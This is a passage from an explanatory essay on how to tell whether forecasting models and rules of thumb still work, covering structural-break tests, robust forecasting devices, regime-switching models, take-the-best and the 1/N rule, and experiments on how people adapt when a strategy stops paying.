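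In their test, the gambler starts with one dollar and never adds more. At each step the gambler bets that the forecasts will keep being wrong in the way they have been so far. For forecasts one month ahead, if the probabilities are right, the chance of ever turning the dollar into $100 is at most 1%. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as in the method of Chu and colleagues, so the test isn't an e-detector.

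The Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many economic series together and are among the more sophisticated models in the study, performed worst. In the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the evidence against their US forecasts rose to between 10^15 and 10^36 dollars, depending on the version and how far ahead it forecast. In the euro area, one version's three-month forecasts failed the test by mid-2021, more than a year before inflation peaked. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test applied to the whole record, didn't reject these models' one-month forecasts for either the US or the euro area.

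Even the rule of thumb that inflation will stay where it is had a similar problem. Its one-month forecasts for the euro area looked fine until inflation surged after the pandemic, when the evidence against them rose sharply. The full-record test again showed no problem, because a short bad spell had little effect on the average over more than a decade. Someone using these forecasts in 2022 would have cared much more about the bad spell than about that average.

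The betting test has blind spots of its own. One US model gave ranges that were too wide in the 1990s, and the gambler made about $10,000 by betting on that. In the early 2000s the ranges became too narrow. The forecasts were still wrong, but the gambler was betting on the old mistake and lost money, so the evidence appeared to weaken. Anyone who took the falling total as a sign of recovery would have been mistaken. (The full-record test did worse still on this model, with a p-value of 0.97, since the two errors roughly cancelled out.)

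The betting test also became weaker for longer forecasts. Twelve-month forecasts made in neighbouring months overlap, so the researchers had to split them into twelve separate sequences, each with a twelfth of the data. At longer horizons, the full-record test gave strong evidence that the US version of the no-change rule was poorly calibrated, while the betting test gave little. The two tests measure different things, so it makes sense to run both.

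### Changes too small to matter

A sensitive monitor will also eventually detect changes too small to matter. If a rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, a good monitor will detect the drop after enough decisions. The alarm will be correct, but few people should abandon the rule because of it.

*Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a volunteer with type 1 diabetes who wore an insulin pump that adjusted its own doses and a sensor that measured blood glucose about every five minutes for 50 hours. The researchers used the first 100 readings, recorded overnight, as the baseline and ran four standard monitoring methods on the rest. All four signalled a change before any reading had left the range the researchers treated as normal, 4 to 12 millimoles per litre. The changes were real, since glucose rises after meals, but the pump was handling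 them.

Their own method raises an alarm only if the average moves away from its baseline by more than Δ, a tolerance the user chooses. At each step it splits the new data at any apparent changes, estimates the average of each stretch, and compares each estimate with the baseline. The average can therefore change any number of times within the tolerance without triggering an alarm. With Δ set at 4 millimoles per litre, the method raised no alarm in the whole 50 hours.

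Statistics alone can't determine Δ, because the choice depends on the consequences of keeping or abandoning the rule. For a rule of thumb, a natural choice is the drop in accuracy at which the best alternative would do better. If a slower and more expensive method is right 85% of the time, the user of a 95% rule has no reason to switch until the rule falls below 85%, and perhaps not even then. Setting the tolerance this wide also avoids many pointless alarms. If no good alternative exists, an alarm is useful mainly as a warning to be careful.

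Even a correct alarm may not improve decisions much. Eklund and colleagues used simulations and many British and American economic series to test a forecaster who monitors for breaks and, after an alarm, gradually switches to a model that uses only the newer data. Monitoring improved the forecasts only slightly. Small breaks were hard to detect, alarms came late, and the forecaster then had to wait for enough new data to estimate the new model. Methods that always gave less weight to old data, without trying to detect breaks, generally worked better.

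## Forecasting that adapts before a break is proved

A forecaster who waits for a test or an alarm may keep using a broken model for years. Hendry and fellow econometricians Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle therefore recommend methods that recover quickly without waiting for proof of a break.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) sets out several conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, the relevant information must exist and arrive in time, and the model must already use it. The forecaster also needs a way to pick the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. These conditions rarely all hold at once. Economists faced the same problem in October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, when Shoup, Friedman and Mack warned that times had changed so much since the late 1930s that "relations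 existing then may not exist at all today".

### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

Suppose a café owner expects 100 customers every day and ignores the weather, although rain keeps people away. The forecasts are poor, but they don't get much worse over time, because the wet and dry days balance out. Then the office next door closes and the average falls to 80. The forecasts are now 20 too high on average, and they will stay too high until the owner changes the number. Even a perfect model of how rain affects customers would not prevent this error.

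Castle and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the world is stable, a model that leaves out important variables still has errors that average zero and are about as large as its past fit suggested. If the effects of the variables change but the average of the series doesn't, the errors get larger but still average zero. For example, if rain began to keep twice as many people away while the café's average stayed at 100, the owner's forecasts would be less accurate but not consistently too high. A location shift changes the average itself, so it produces errors in the same direction period after period, even if the model was exactly right until then.

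Most economic models make this worse because they pull forecasts back towards a long-run average or trend. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plotted a series of two-year forecasts of US GDP. During the recession that began in 2007, the forecasts kept heading back up towards the old trend while GDP was falling, and the large errors continued almost until GDP reached its lowest point. Castle and Hendry call such charts "hedgehog" graphs because the forecasts stick out from the actual data like spines.

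### Forecasts that recover after one observation

The following equation has the same kind of pull towards an average:

y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run average and r is the share of last period's gap from the average that carries over to this period. If m is 10, r is 0.5 and the last value was 12, the forecast is 11.

Now suppose m falls from 10 to 8. The series soon settles around 8. But in the old model, half of the gap to 10 still closes each period, so when the last value is 8, it forecasts 9. Its average error is (1 − r) × 2, or 1, in every period after the fall.

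One remedy is differencing, which means forecasting from recent changes instead of from a fixed average. The forecast becomes

y(t−1) + r(y(t−1) − y(t−2))

This formula doesn't contain m, so a change in m can't make it permanently wrong. It is equivalent to adding the old model's latest error to that model's new forecast. If the old model was 1 too high last time, the forecaster subtracts 1 this time. This removes the bias after one observation from the new regime. But the latest error also contains last period's noise, so adding it doubles the noise variance.

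If the noise variance is 0.25, the mean squared errors (the squared bias plus the variance) are as follows:

| Period | Old model | Differenced forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in m | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The period when m falls | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Every later period | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The old model is still better if m doesn't change or changes only a little. With these numbers, a fall of less than 1 gives a squared bias smaller than 0.25, which is less than the error added by the differenced forecast's extra noise. The old model is also better after a one-off freak result. It misses that result and then carries on as before, but the differenced forecast treats the result as a shift and makes a second mistake in the opposite direction.

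How often shifts occur also matters. If a forecaster with the old model would need ten periods to notice the fall and correct m, the differenced forecast has the smaller total error only when falls of this size come more often than about once every 36 periods. Castle and colleagues compare such methods, which they call robust forecasting devices, to insurance, with noisier forecasts in quiet times as the premium.

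If the forecaster adds the average of the last four errors to each forecast, instead of only the latest error, the mean squared error eventually settles at 0.31 rather than 0.50, but removing the whole bias takes four observations instead of one. Castle and Hendry likewise found that averaging the last four growth rates made the error margins of their forecasts much narrower than using only the latest one.

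Castle and colleagues fitted models to UK GDP growth up to 2007 and used them to forecast growth from 2008 to mid-2011, a period that included the same recession. A vector autoregression gave some of the worst forecasts, while a differenced version with the same coefficients gave some of the best.

The ordinary models forecast unemployment well, however. The unemployment rate rose only from 5.5% to 8%, even though GDP fell by 6%. Differencing did not improve the forecasts and made those for 2010 worse. In the same exercise for 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when unemployment did shift, the robust devices forecast better. Someone forecasting in 2008 would have had to choose a method without knowing whether unemployment would shift.

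One compromise is to average several forecasts. Castle and Hendry report that in simulations, averaging the forecasts from an econometric model, a robust device and a simple autoregression often did nearly as well as the best single method. But in the British data, the averaged forecast never ranked first or second.

Robust devices also depend heavily on the latest figure. If a statistical office first publishes a number that is too low, the differenced forecast changes just as it would after a real fall. This is a serious weakness with heavily revised figures such as Canadian productivity. Robust devices can also only react to shifts that have already happened, and Castle and Hendry acknowledge that no known method protects against one that comes after the forecast. They also warn against using a robust device to set policy just because it forecasts well, since its users already know that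 it describes the economy wrongly.

### Regime-switching models

A differenced forecast reacts the same way to every error, whether or not the world has changed. A regime-switching model instead estimates the probability that it has. James Hamilton introduced the approach to economics in 1989, and his *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016) illustrates it with an economy that moves into and out of recession. The analyst specifies a few regimes, how the data behave in each, and the probability of moving from one to another. The regime can't be observed directly, so the model estimates its probability from the data.

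For the rule of thumb that was right 95% of the time and may have dropped to 80%, the model has two regimes, one for each accuracy rate. Before each use, it adjusts their probabilities for the chance that the rule has just changed. After each result, it updates them by Bayes' rule, according to how well each regime predicted the result.

Suppose that the chance of a drop is about 0.8% before each use and that, for simplicity, the rule never recovers. Successes lower the probability that the rule has dropped, but the chance of a new drop keeps raising it, so after a long run of successes it settles at about 5%. Then the rule fails. The chance of a failure is 20% if the rule has dropped and 5% if it hasn't, so the new probability of a drop is

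(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.17

A second failure in a row raises the probability that the rule has broken to about 47%, and a third raises it to about 78%. The forecast chance that the next use will fail rises from under 6% before the first failure to about 17% after the third, and the user never has to decide that the rule has broken.

This lets the user act on partial evidence instead of waiting for an alarm. For example, a user might start checking important decisions by a slower method after the second failure. The probabilities can be unstable, though. Kahn and Rich's model of US productivity, whose estimate for a single quarter swung so sharply, was a regime-switching model.

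A more basic objection is that these models contain only the regimes the analyst put in. The standard formulas in *Regime-Switching Models* divide the probability among a fixed number of regimes. Suppose the rule of thumb now works only 50% of the time, but the least reliable regime in the model is 80%. The failures will soon push the probability of that regime close to 100%. The model will then put the chance of failure at about 20%, however often the rule fails, and a user who looks only at the regime probabilities will think the model has correctly identified the problem.

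Some versions relax this limit. *Markov Switching* (2020), an overview of the field, covers infinite hidden Markov models, which can add regimes as the data require, and change-point models, in which the series can move to an entirely new regime. Both are a real improvement, but they can't describe a new regime until there are results from it. An analyst with only two or three such results has to rely mostly on assumptions about what new regimes tend to look like.

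Regime switching can also make a robust device harmful. If an economy usually recovers from recessions by itself and the model already allows for this, adding the latest error to the model's forecast will make it too pessimistic just as the recovery starts.

### How much old data to keep

Discarding all the results from before a suspected change in a rule is often a mistake, because the results since then may be too few to give a good estimate.

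Suppose a rule of thumb has been used 120 times, and its failure rate rose from 5% to 20% after the first 100 uses. An estimate of the new rate from the last 20 results has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8.9 percentage points. Adding the seven results from just before the change biases the estimate downwards but makes it less noisy, and the typical error falls to 8.0 points. Adding all 100 old results raises it to 12.7 points.

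If the failure rate had risen only to 10%, the user would do better to ignore the change and use all 120 results, even though the rate had doubled. The typical error would be 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points using only the last 20 results.

Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied this trade-off in the 2000s. They showed that ignoring a small break can improve forecasts, and that including some data from before a break can help even when the break is worth modelling. The ideal amount of old data is hard to choose because it depends on the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same few results.

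Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, worked out how large a break must be before it is worth discarding the old data. If the forecaster knows when the break happened, it must be larger than one standard error, the typical error in an estimate of the break's size. In the example, the rise to 10% is about 0.7 standard errors and the rise to 20% is about 1.6, so only the rise to 20% is large enough.

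If the forecaster has to estimate the date of the break, the threshold is higher. It is about 1.2 standard errors for a break 85% of the way through the record, and about 3 for a break 15% of the way through. The threshold is higher for early breaks because forecasters tend to date them too late and so throw away good data. They tend to date late breaks too early, which leaves in a few old observations that can even help by reducing noise.

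Boot and Pick turned this into a test of whether a change was large enough that forecasting from the newer data alone would be more accurate. Andrews's test, by contrast, checks for any change at all. For a break in the middle of the record, Boot and Pick's 5% threshold is nearly twice as high as Andrews's.

They applied both tests to 130 monthly US economic series, using ten years of data at a time, for forecasts from 1970 to 2015. With a model that used one past month, Andrews's test found a break in 22% of cases and their test in 10%. With six past months, the figures were 11% and 4%. Where at least one test found a break, following theirs instead of Andrews's cut the mean squared forecast error by 5% with the one-month model and 7% with the six-month model. Most of the breaks that a standard test finds in such data are therefore probably real but not worth acting on.

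This is compatible with the argument by Hendry and his colleagues that breaks cause most forecasting disasters, because they are concerned with shifts that are large compared with the noise. Around 2009, after the financial crisis, Boot and Pick's test indicated about as many breaks as Andrews's did. A forecaster can reasonably ignore most breaks and still want protection against the few large ones.

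### Testing whether forecasts have broken down

Forecasters can also test the forecasts directly, without asking whether the underlying relation has changed. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as forecast errors significantly worse than the model's fit to past data led one to expect. In its simplest form, their test works as follows:

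1. Fit the model to an initial stretch of data and calculate its average squared error there.
2. Use the model to forecast later observations, and subtract that average from each squared forecast error. The result is the "surprise loss".
3. Average the surprise losses and divide by their standard error. A value above 1.64 is evidence of a breakdown at the 5% level.

In the earlier example, the old model's mean squared error was 0.25 before m fell and 1.25 afterwards, so the average surprise loss after the fall is 1. The café owner who ignores the rain would pass the test until the office closed, because the forecasts were no worse than their record. (Models nearly always fit the data used to build them better than new data, so Giacomini and Rossi also provide a correction for this.)

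The test has an advantage over many break tests when a model's inputs are unstable. Giacomini and Rossi simulated inflation data that depended on unemployment in a fixed way, using actual US unemployment data as the input. A leading break test wrongly reported a change in the relation every time. Their test gave false alarms at about the intended rate, except when the initial stretch of data was short.

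A breakdown doesn't always mean the model needs replacing. Like Andrews's end-of-sample test, this test can't distinguish a change in the relation from noisier data, which require only wider margins of error. It was also worse than the break test at detecting a single lasting shift in an average, though better when the average kept switching back and forth.

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to the Phillips curve, the relation economists use to forecast inflation from unemployment. Using data as first published, from 1978 to 2001, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one year ahead but little in forecasts three months ahead. Using revised data from 1948 to 2004, they found some evidence of a breakdown one month ahead and none at longer horizons.

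They also looked for economic variables that could predict the surprise losses. In year-ahead forecasts, the losses were related to how volatile inflation had been and how gradually the Federal Reserve adjusted interest rates. The fitted losses pointed to breakdowns while Paul Volcker chaired the Fed, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. A forecaster could in principle watch such variables for signs that a model is about to fail.

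*Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) found serious weaknesses in Giacomini and Rossi's test. The analyst has to choose in advance where the initial stretch of data ends, and a bad choice can hide a break. In one simulation of 150 observations, the noise variance fell from 11 to 1 after the first 50 and returned to 11 for the last 50. Giacomini and Rossi's test detected a change about 30% of the time when the initial stretch was 40 observations long, and 68% when it was 100. One of Perron and Yamamoto's tests, which tries many end points for the initial stretch and allows for several breaks, detected a change 99% of the time.

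A larger break can be harder to detect than a smaller one. Many forecasting models use the last value of a series to predict the next. If the data used to fit such a model include a large shift in the average, the estimated weight on the last value moves towards 1, so the model predicts that the next value will be roughly the same as the last. Its errors then jump when a shift occurs but quickly return to normal. The larger the shift, the more this brief jump looks like a single outlier, and in some simulations the test's chance of detecting the shift fell to zero.

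The adaptation that makes forecasts recover also removes the evidence that something changed. Perron and Yamamoto therefore recommend testing for breaks with a model fitted once to early data and never updated, even though an updated model usually forecasts better. A forecaster could use an adaptive model for decisions and keep an unchanged copy of the old one to check for breaks.

Perron and Yamamoto then retested the Phillips curve on data from 1959 to 2018. With the model frozen, their tests found strong evidence of changes in its accuracy at every horizon from one month to a year, while versions of Giacomini and Rossi's test mostly found little or no evidence. But Perron and Yamamoto's tests detect improvements as well as failures, so some of those changes may have been gains in accuracy.

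## Checking whether the environment still suits the rule

Break tests, alarms and adaptive forecasts help only after a rule has failed, usually several times. A café owner can recover from a few bad forecasts, but a family that crosses a frozen lake every March might not survive one bad crossing. If the family knows why the crossing has been safe, it doesn't have to wait for a failure. The ice held because the winters were cold, so someone can drill a hole near the shore and measure the ice before anyone crosses.

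In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their colleagues built their research programme on ecological rationality around this idea. They study which environments a rule succeeds or fails in, and why. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade.

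Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* gives the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings the player to the right place without calculating wind, spin or distance, but it works only if the ball is already high in the air. If the ball has just left the bat, the player should instead run so that the ball seems to rise at a constant rate. A player who knows when the first method works can switch before missing a catch, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it had worked 95% of the time.

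Gigerenzer, in *Why Heuristics Work*, lists ten common rules of thumb with the conditions under which each does well. Three of them, with examples of how the condition might lapse, are as follows:

| Rule | What must hold | How it might lapse |
|---|---|---|
| If you have heard of only one of two cities, guess that it is larger | People hear more about large cities than small ones | A small city becomes famous for a disaster |
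| If there is a default option, accept it | Whoever set the default wants what you want | An insurer makes its most profitable policy the default |
| Do what most people around you do | The environment changes slowly or not at all | The neighbours still cross the lake after a warm winter |

In all three cases, a user could notice the lapse before the rule gave a single wrong answer.

### Take-the-best and its conditions

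Gigerenzer and colleagues have studied one rule, take-the-best, in unusual detail. People can use it to judge which of two options scores higher on something they can't observe directly, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two applicants will do better in a job. They rely on cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether the city has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right option when one option has it and the other doesn't. The rule has three steps:

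1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the option that has it.

The user ignores all the remaining cues, even if they all favour the other option. The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, in which the user gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues each option has, and picks the option with the higher total.

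Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out when ignoring the later cues doesn't reduce accuracy. The cues' weights in a weighted sum must be in the same order as their validities, and each weight must be at least as large as all the later weights combined. Take-the-best and the weighted sum then make the same choices, so no weighted sum of the same cues can fit the data better than take-the-best.

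Suppose an employer compares two applicants on four cues: a good degree, a strong reference, relevant experience and a good interview. If the true weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, an applicant with only the degree scores 8, and one with the other three cues scores 7. So if only one applicant has the degree, the employer can safely choose that applicant and ignore the other cues. If both or neither have it, the employer can turn to the reference, which outweighs experience and interview together by 4 to 3.

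Now suppose many weak applicants start to get good degrees, and the weights become 4, 3, 2 and 1. The applicant with only the degree scores 4 and the other scores 6. Take-the-best still picks the first applicant, which is now a mistake. The order of the cues hasn't changed, with the degree still first, so an employer who checked only the order would see nothing wrong.

The damage may be small, however. With four yes-or-no cues, there are 16 kinds of applicant and 120 pairings of different kinds. If the cues have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, take-the-best picks the worse applicant in only three of those pairings, and the two applicants are equally good in another five. Even if all four weights became equal, it would be wrong in only nine pairings, with 27 ties. The real error rate depends on which pairings the employer meets. If the final choice is often between someone with only a famous degree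 and someone with everything else, the rule will fail far more often than it does across all 120 pairings.

A broken condition is therefore an early warning, but the user still has to work out how much it matters. An alarm based on errors would respond slowly here, because other hiring mistakes would hide such a small increase in errors.

### Why simple rules win when data are scarce

Take-the-best was more accurate than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for estimating the weights, even though it ignores readily available information. In the 1990s Gigerenzer's group had expected it to do slightly worse, because ignoring information seemed bound to lose some accuracy. When they described the contest in talks, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and none guessed that it would win.

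Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They set up each method on one half of the data and tested it on the other. Regression fitted the first half better, but on average take-the-best was more accurate on the second. Tallying, which just counts the cues in favour of each option, was also more accurate than regression on the second half. Take-the-best needed only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression.

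The explanation is a standard result in statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a hundred people each collected a small sample from the same world and fit the same kind of model to it, bias would be the gap between the average of their models and the truth. Variance would be how much their models differed because their samples differed by chance. Noise is the error that no model could remove.

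A flexible model can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also matches accidental patterns in the sample, so its variance is high. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves fitted those 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. In an artificial version where the true pattern had degree 3, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could reproduce the pattern.

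A forecaster who keeps a few outdated results to steady an estimate makes the same tradeoff. In both cases, a little bias is worth accepting for a large reduction in variance, provided relevant data are scarce or noisy. More data reduce variance but not bias, so complex methods tend to catch up with simple ones as data accumulate.

A simple rule can therefore become the wrong choice without becoming less accurate. Many retail managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and one study found that this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. If customers started buying only once a year, the rule would begin to fail, and a shop that tracked the rule's errors would eventually notice. But if the shop collected far more data on each customer, the statistical model might become more accurate than the rule, even if the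 rule worked as well as before. The shop would never discover this by tracking the rule's errors. It would have to notice that its data were no longer scarce, or keep testing the statistical model.

Researchers disagree about how much data a rival method needs to beat take-the-best. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city question against a neural network and other complex methods. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they had learned from more. Henry Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. Brighton's test is fairer, but a list of cities is a tiny data set for a neural network, so the result doesn't extend to problems with millions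 of examples.

Checking the cue weights isn't enough either. Even when they guarantee that take-the-best can fit the environment, another method may learn faster from a small sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment that met this condition, with each cue outweighing all the later ones combined. They compared take-the-best with a version that orders the cues more carefully, by recalculating each one's validity after taking the earlier cues into account. Neither had any noticeable bias, but the more careful version predicted better because its variance was lower. Plain take-the-best won in another artificial environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible.

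### Splitting money equally

The best-known real-world test of this reasoning comes from investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to divide money among assets to get the best return for a given level of risk, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the funds. Researchers call this the 1/N rule, where N is the number of assets.

Markowitz's method requires estimates of each asset's average return, its variance, and how it moves with every other asset. For 50 assets, that is 1,325 estimates. The 1/N rule requires none, so it has no variance in the statistical sense, though it may have a large bias.

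In a 2009 study, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems, such as how to divide money among ten American industries. Each optimising method used the previous ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month. The researchers then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process until the data ran out.

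Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first of the 15 on certainty-equivalent return, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. It ranked second on turnover, the amount of trading a method requires, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, the extra return per unit of risk. None of the optimising methods consistently earned more than 1/N.

Optimisation should win with enough data, but according to Gigerenzer, the study estimated that 50 assets would require 500 years of it. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) add in *Heuristics* that the market would also have to be stable, since only a small part of a long financial record may be relevant to current conditions. An investor can't get 500 years of relevant data by waiting, because structural breaks make the old data obsolete.

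The 1/N rule therefore does best when returns are hard to predict, there are many assets and the record is short. An investor can check the last two by counting. But the rule also depends on somebody having drawn up a sensible list of assets, a condition these comparisons didn't test. If a pension plan offers nine technology funds and one bond fund, an equal split puts 90% of the savings in technology. Someone who has used the rule safely for twenty years could take on far more risk just because the plan added funds.

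### Whether people notice a change

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their rules when the environment changes. If they always did, formal checks would add little. When people recognise only one of two Swiss cities, relying on recognition gives the right answer 86% of the time for which is larger, but only 51% of the time for distance from Interlaken, which is little better than chance. In an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge population and only 54% to judge distance. Similarly, many Stanford students judged Chernobyl to be smaller than "Heingjing", a city the experimenter had made up. They knew that Chernobyl was famous for a reason unrelated to its size.

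In these cases, people could tell from the question itself that the rule didn't suit it. A mismatch is harder to notice when the question stays the same but the right method changes.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which strategy to use from the rewards it brings. Their participants chose repeatedly between investments with several attributes. When a single attribute determined which investment was better, participants learned within minutes to use a simple rule. The theory works as follows:

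1. A person has an expectancy for each strategy, which is a number that starts from experience with similar tasks.
2. The person picks a strategy with a probability proportional to its expectancy.
3. After each decision, the person adds the payoff to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it.

In several experiments, the theory gave the choices that people actually made an average probability of 74 to 79%.

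*The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people made 180 choices between the shares of two companies. Participants could buy up to six cues for a penny each and earned seven pence for a correct choice. Anyone who bought all six would therefore make at most a penny, while guessing at random would earn 3.5 pence on average. Yet weighing all the evidence described people's early choices better than take-the-best did, and take-the-best became the better description only after many rounds of feedback. People learn through experience which strategy earns more, even when they could have worked it out at the start with simple arithmetic.

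The theory also implies that success makes people slow to change. Suppose each success adds one point to a strategy's expectancy. A familiar strategy has 95 points and an alternative has 5, so the person tries the alternative in one decision out of twenty. Then the world changes, and only the alternative works. The familiar strategy keeps its 95 points, so the alternative needs 90 successes before the person is equally likely to choose either. On average, that would take about 380 decisions.

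Old successes count against the new evidence here, which the reset to zero in Page's CUSUM prevents. Like the guard who stopped checking noises, the person also rarely tries the alternative, and so rarely finds out that it has become better.

In a 2006 experiment, Bröder and Schiffer tested how people respond when the best strategy changes. Participants chose between the shares of three companies in two rounds of 80 choices, and each piece of information, or cue, that they bought reduced their winnings by 4%. The payoffs favored relying on the best cue for some participants and weighing all the cues for others. After the first round, the experimenters switched the payoffs for half the participants and gave half of those a hint that something had changed.

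Rieskamp reanalysed the results by classifying each participant according to which of the two strategies better matched their choices. The shares using the better-paying strategy in the second round were:

| What paid in the second round | Payoffs unchanged | Payoffs switched |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the best cue | 77% | 65% |
| Weighing all the cues | 70% | 27% |

On these figures, people who had learned to weigh everything mostly adapted, and people who had learned to rely on one cue mostly didn't. But Bröder and Schiffer, whose own analysis included three more strategies that combine several cues, found no switch to take-the-best even when it had become the better choice. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reports that people who weighed everything were, if anything, slightly more likely to get stuck. So whether people who had learned to weigh everything appear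 to adapt depends on how researchers classify their choices. In both analyses, many people kept using an outdated strategy.

The hint barely helped, and neither did moving people to a similar but different task. Yet comparable participants did well when the task was new. Across 11 such conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with how well it was rewarded, with a correlation of 0.83. People seem to be reasonably good at choosing a rule for a new task and poor at dropping one that has become a habit. The habits in this experiment had formed over only 80 choices, but Rieskamp's model implied that people who had learned to rely on one cue would need roughly 100 more choices after the experiment ended before weighing the evidence became their most likely strategy. The participants seemed to be adapting somewhat faster than the model predicted.

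### Overreaction and underreaction

People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a change that hasn't happened. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method and shifted considerable resources to follow them, but the industry never made the switch. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had missed a real change when it dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, which contributed to its eventual bankruptcy.

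Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied both mistakes in the laboratory. A computer drew balls from an urn that contained mostly red ones, with a fixed chance before each draw of switching permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. Participants knew that chance and the contents of both urns, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer after every ball. Massey and Wu varied how often switches happened, from 2% to 20% of draws, and how different the urns were. The most similar pair had 60% and 40% red balls, and the most different pair had 90% and 10%.

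They predicted that people would pay too much attention to the balls and too little to the system that produced them. People would therefore react too weakly when switches are common and the balls are informative, and relatively too strongly when switches are rare and the balls provide little information.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago estimated the probability of a switch after each ball in 18 sequences of ten balls. Where switches were common and the balls informative, a typical blue ball should have raised the estimate by about 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. Where switches were rare and the balls uninformative, it should have raised the estimate by about 6 points but raised it by only 2. The shortfall was larger in the first case, as predicted, but people underreacted proportionally at least as much in the second, so these figures alone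 don't show whether the prediction is right.

The second experiment gave a cleaner comparison because Massey and Wu chose sequences with nearly the same correct final answer. Three reds followed by three blues looks like a switch. If switches happen 5% of the time and the urns are 60% and 40% red, the probability that one has happened is 41%. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red looks much less like a switch, but if switches happen 15% of the time and the urns are 80% and 20% red, the probability is again about 41%. Across sequences like these, 32 students tended to overestimate the probability in stable, noisy systems and underestimate it in unstable, informative ones. For 29 of them, this pattern held in most of the comparisons.

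In the third experiment, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for someone using Bayes' rule. Massey and Wu then calculated the probability of a switch at the point when students first predicted blue. It was only 11% on average in the most stable and noisy system, but in the most unstable and informative system, students waited until it was 90%.

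A long-established rule of thumb with noisy results is most like the stable, noisy system, where a few failures can easily persuade people that the world has changed. This seems to conflict with Bröder and Schiffer's finding that participants stuck to their habits. One likely reason is that Massey and Wu's participants knew a switch was possible and had to judge after every ball whether it had happened, while Bröder and Schiffer's were busy choosing shares and nobody regularly asked them whether their strategy still suited the task. If so, people neglect the possibility of change until someone raises it, and then misjudge the evidence. An organisation could deal with the neglect by scheduling reviews of its rules. To judge the evidence better, the reviewers would need to consider how often such rules stop working and how informative the recent results are. Massey and Wu's participants tended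 to underweight both, even when the numbers were on the screen.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts often can't say what rule they are using, so nobody can check its conditions directly. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions under pressure, published an article on when to trust such judgments. They had expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions:

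- The environment must be regular enough that the available cues are reliably related to what happens next.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with enough feedback, to learn those regularities.

Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics many years ahead usually fail the first, however long they have practised. The queen's vulcanologists fail the second, because a volcano that erupts about once in a thousand years gives no one a chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people can feel as sure of a worthless judgment as of a skilled one.

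Feedback must also not be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

These conditions are a good test of whether an intuition was ever worth trusting, but they don't show whether it still is. The Inuit forecasters whose methods began to fail in the 1990s had learned from a lifetime of daily feedback, in weather regular enough to predict. Then the weather changed. An expert's years of practice count for less if the environment has changed since, so someone has to check separately whether it has.

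### Conditions that people discover too late

A serious objection to this approach is that people usually identify a rule's conditions only after they know the right answers. Gigerenzer's group, for example, was surprised to discover that take-the-best worked, and only then worked out why. Similarly, the persistence of the weather became an obvious thing to measure only after the Inuit hunters' forecasts had failed.

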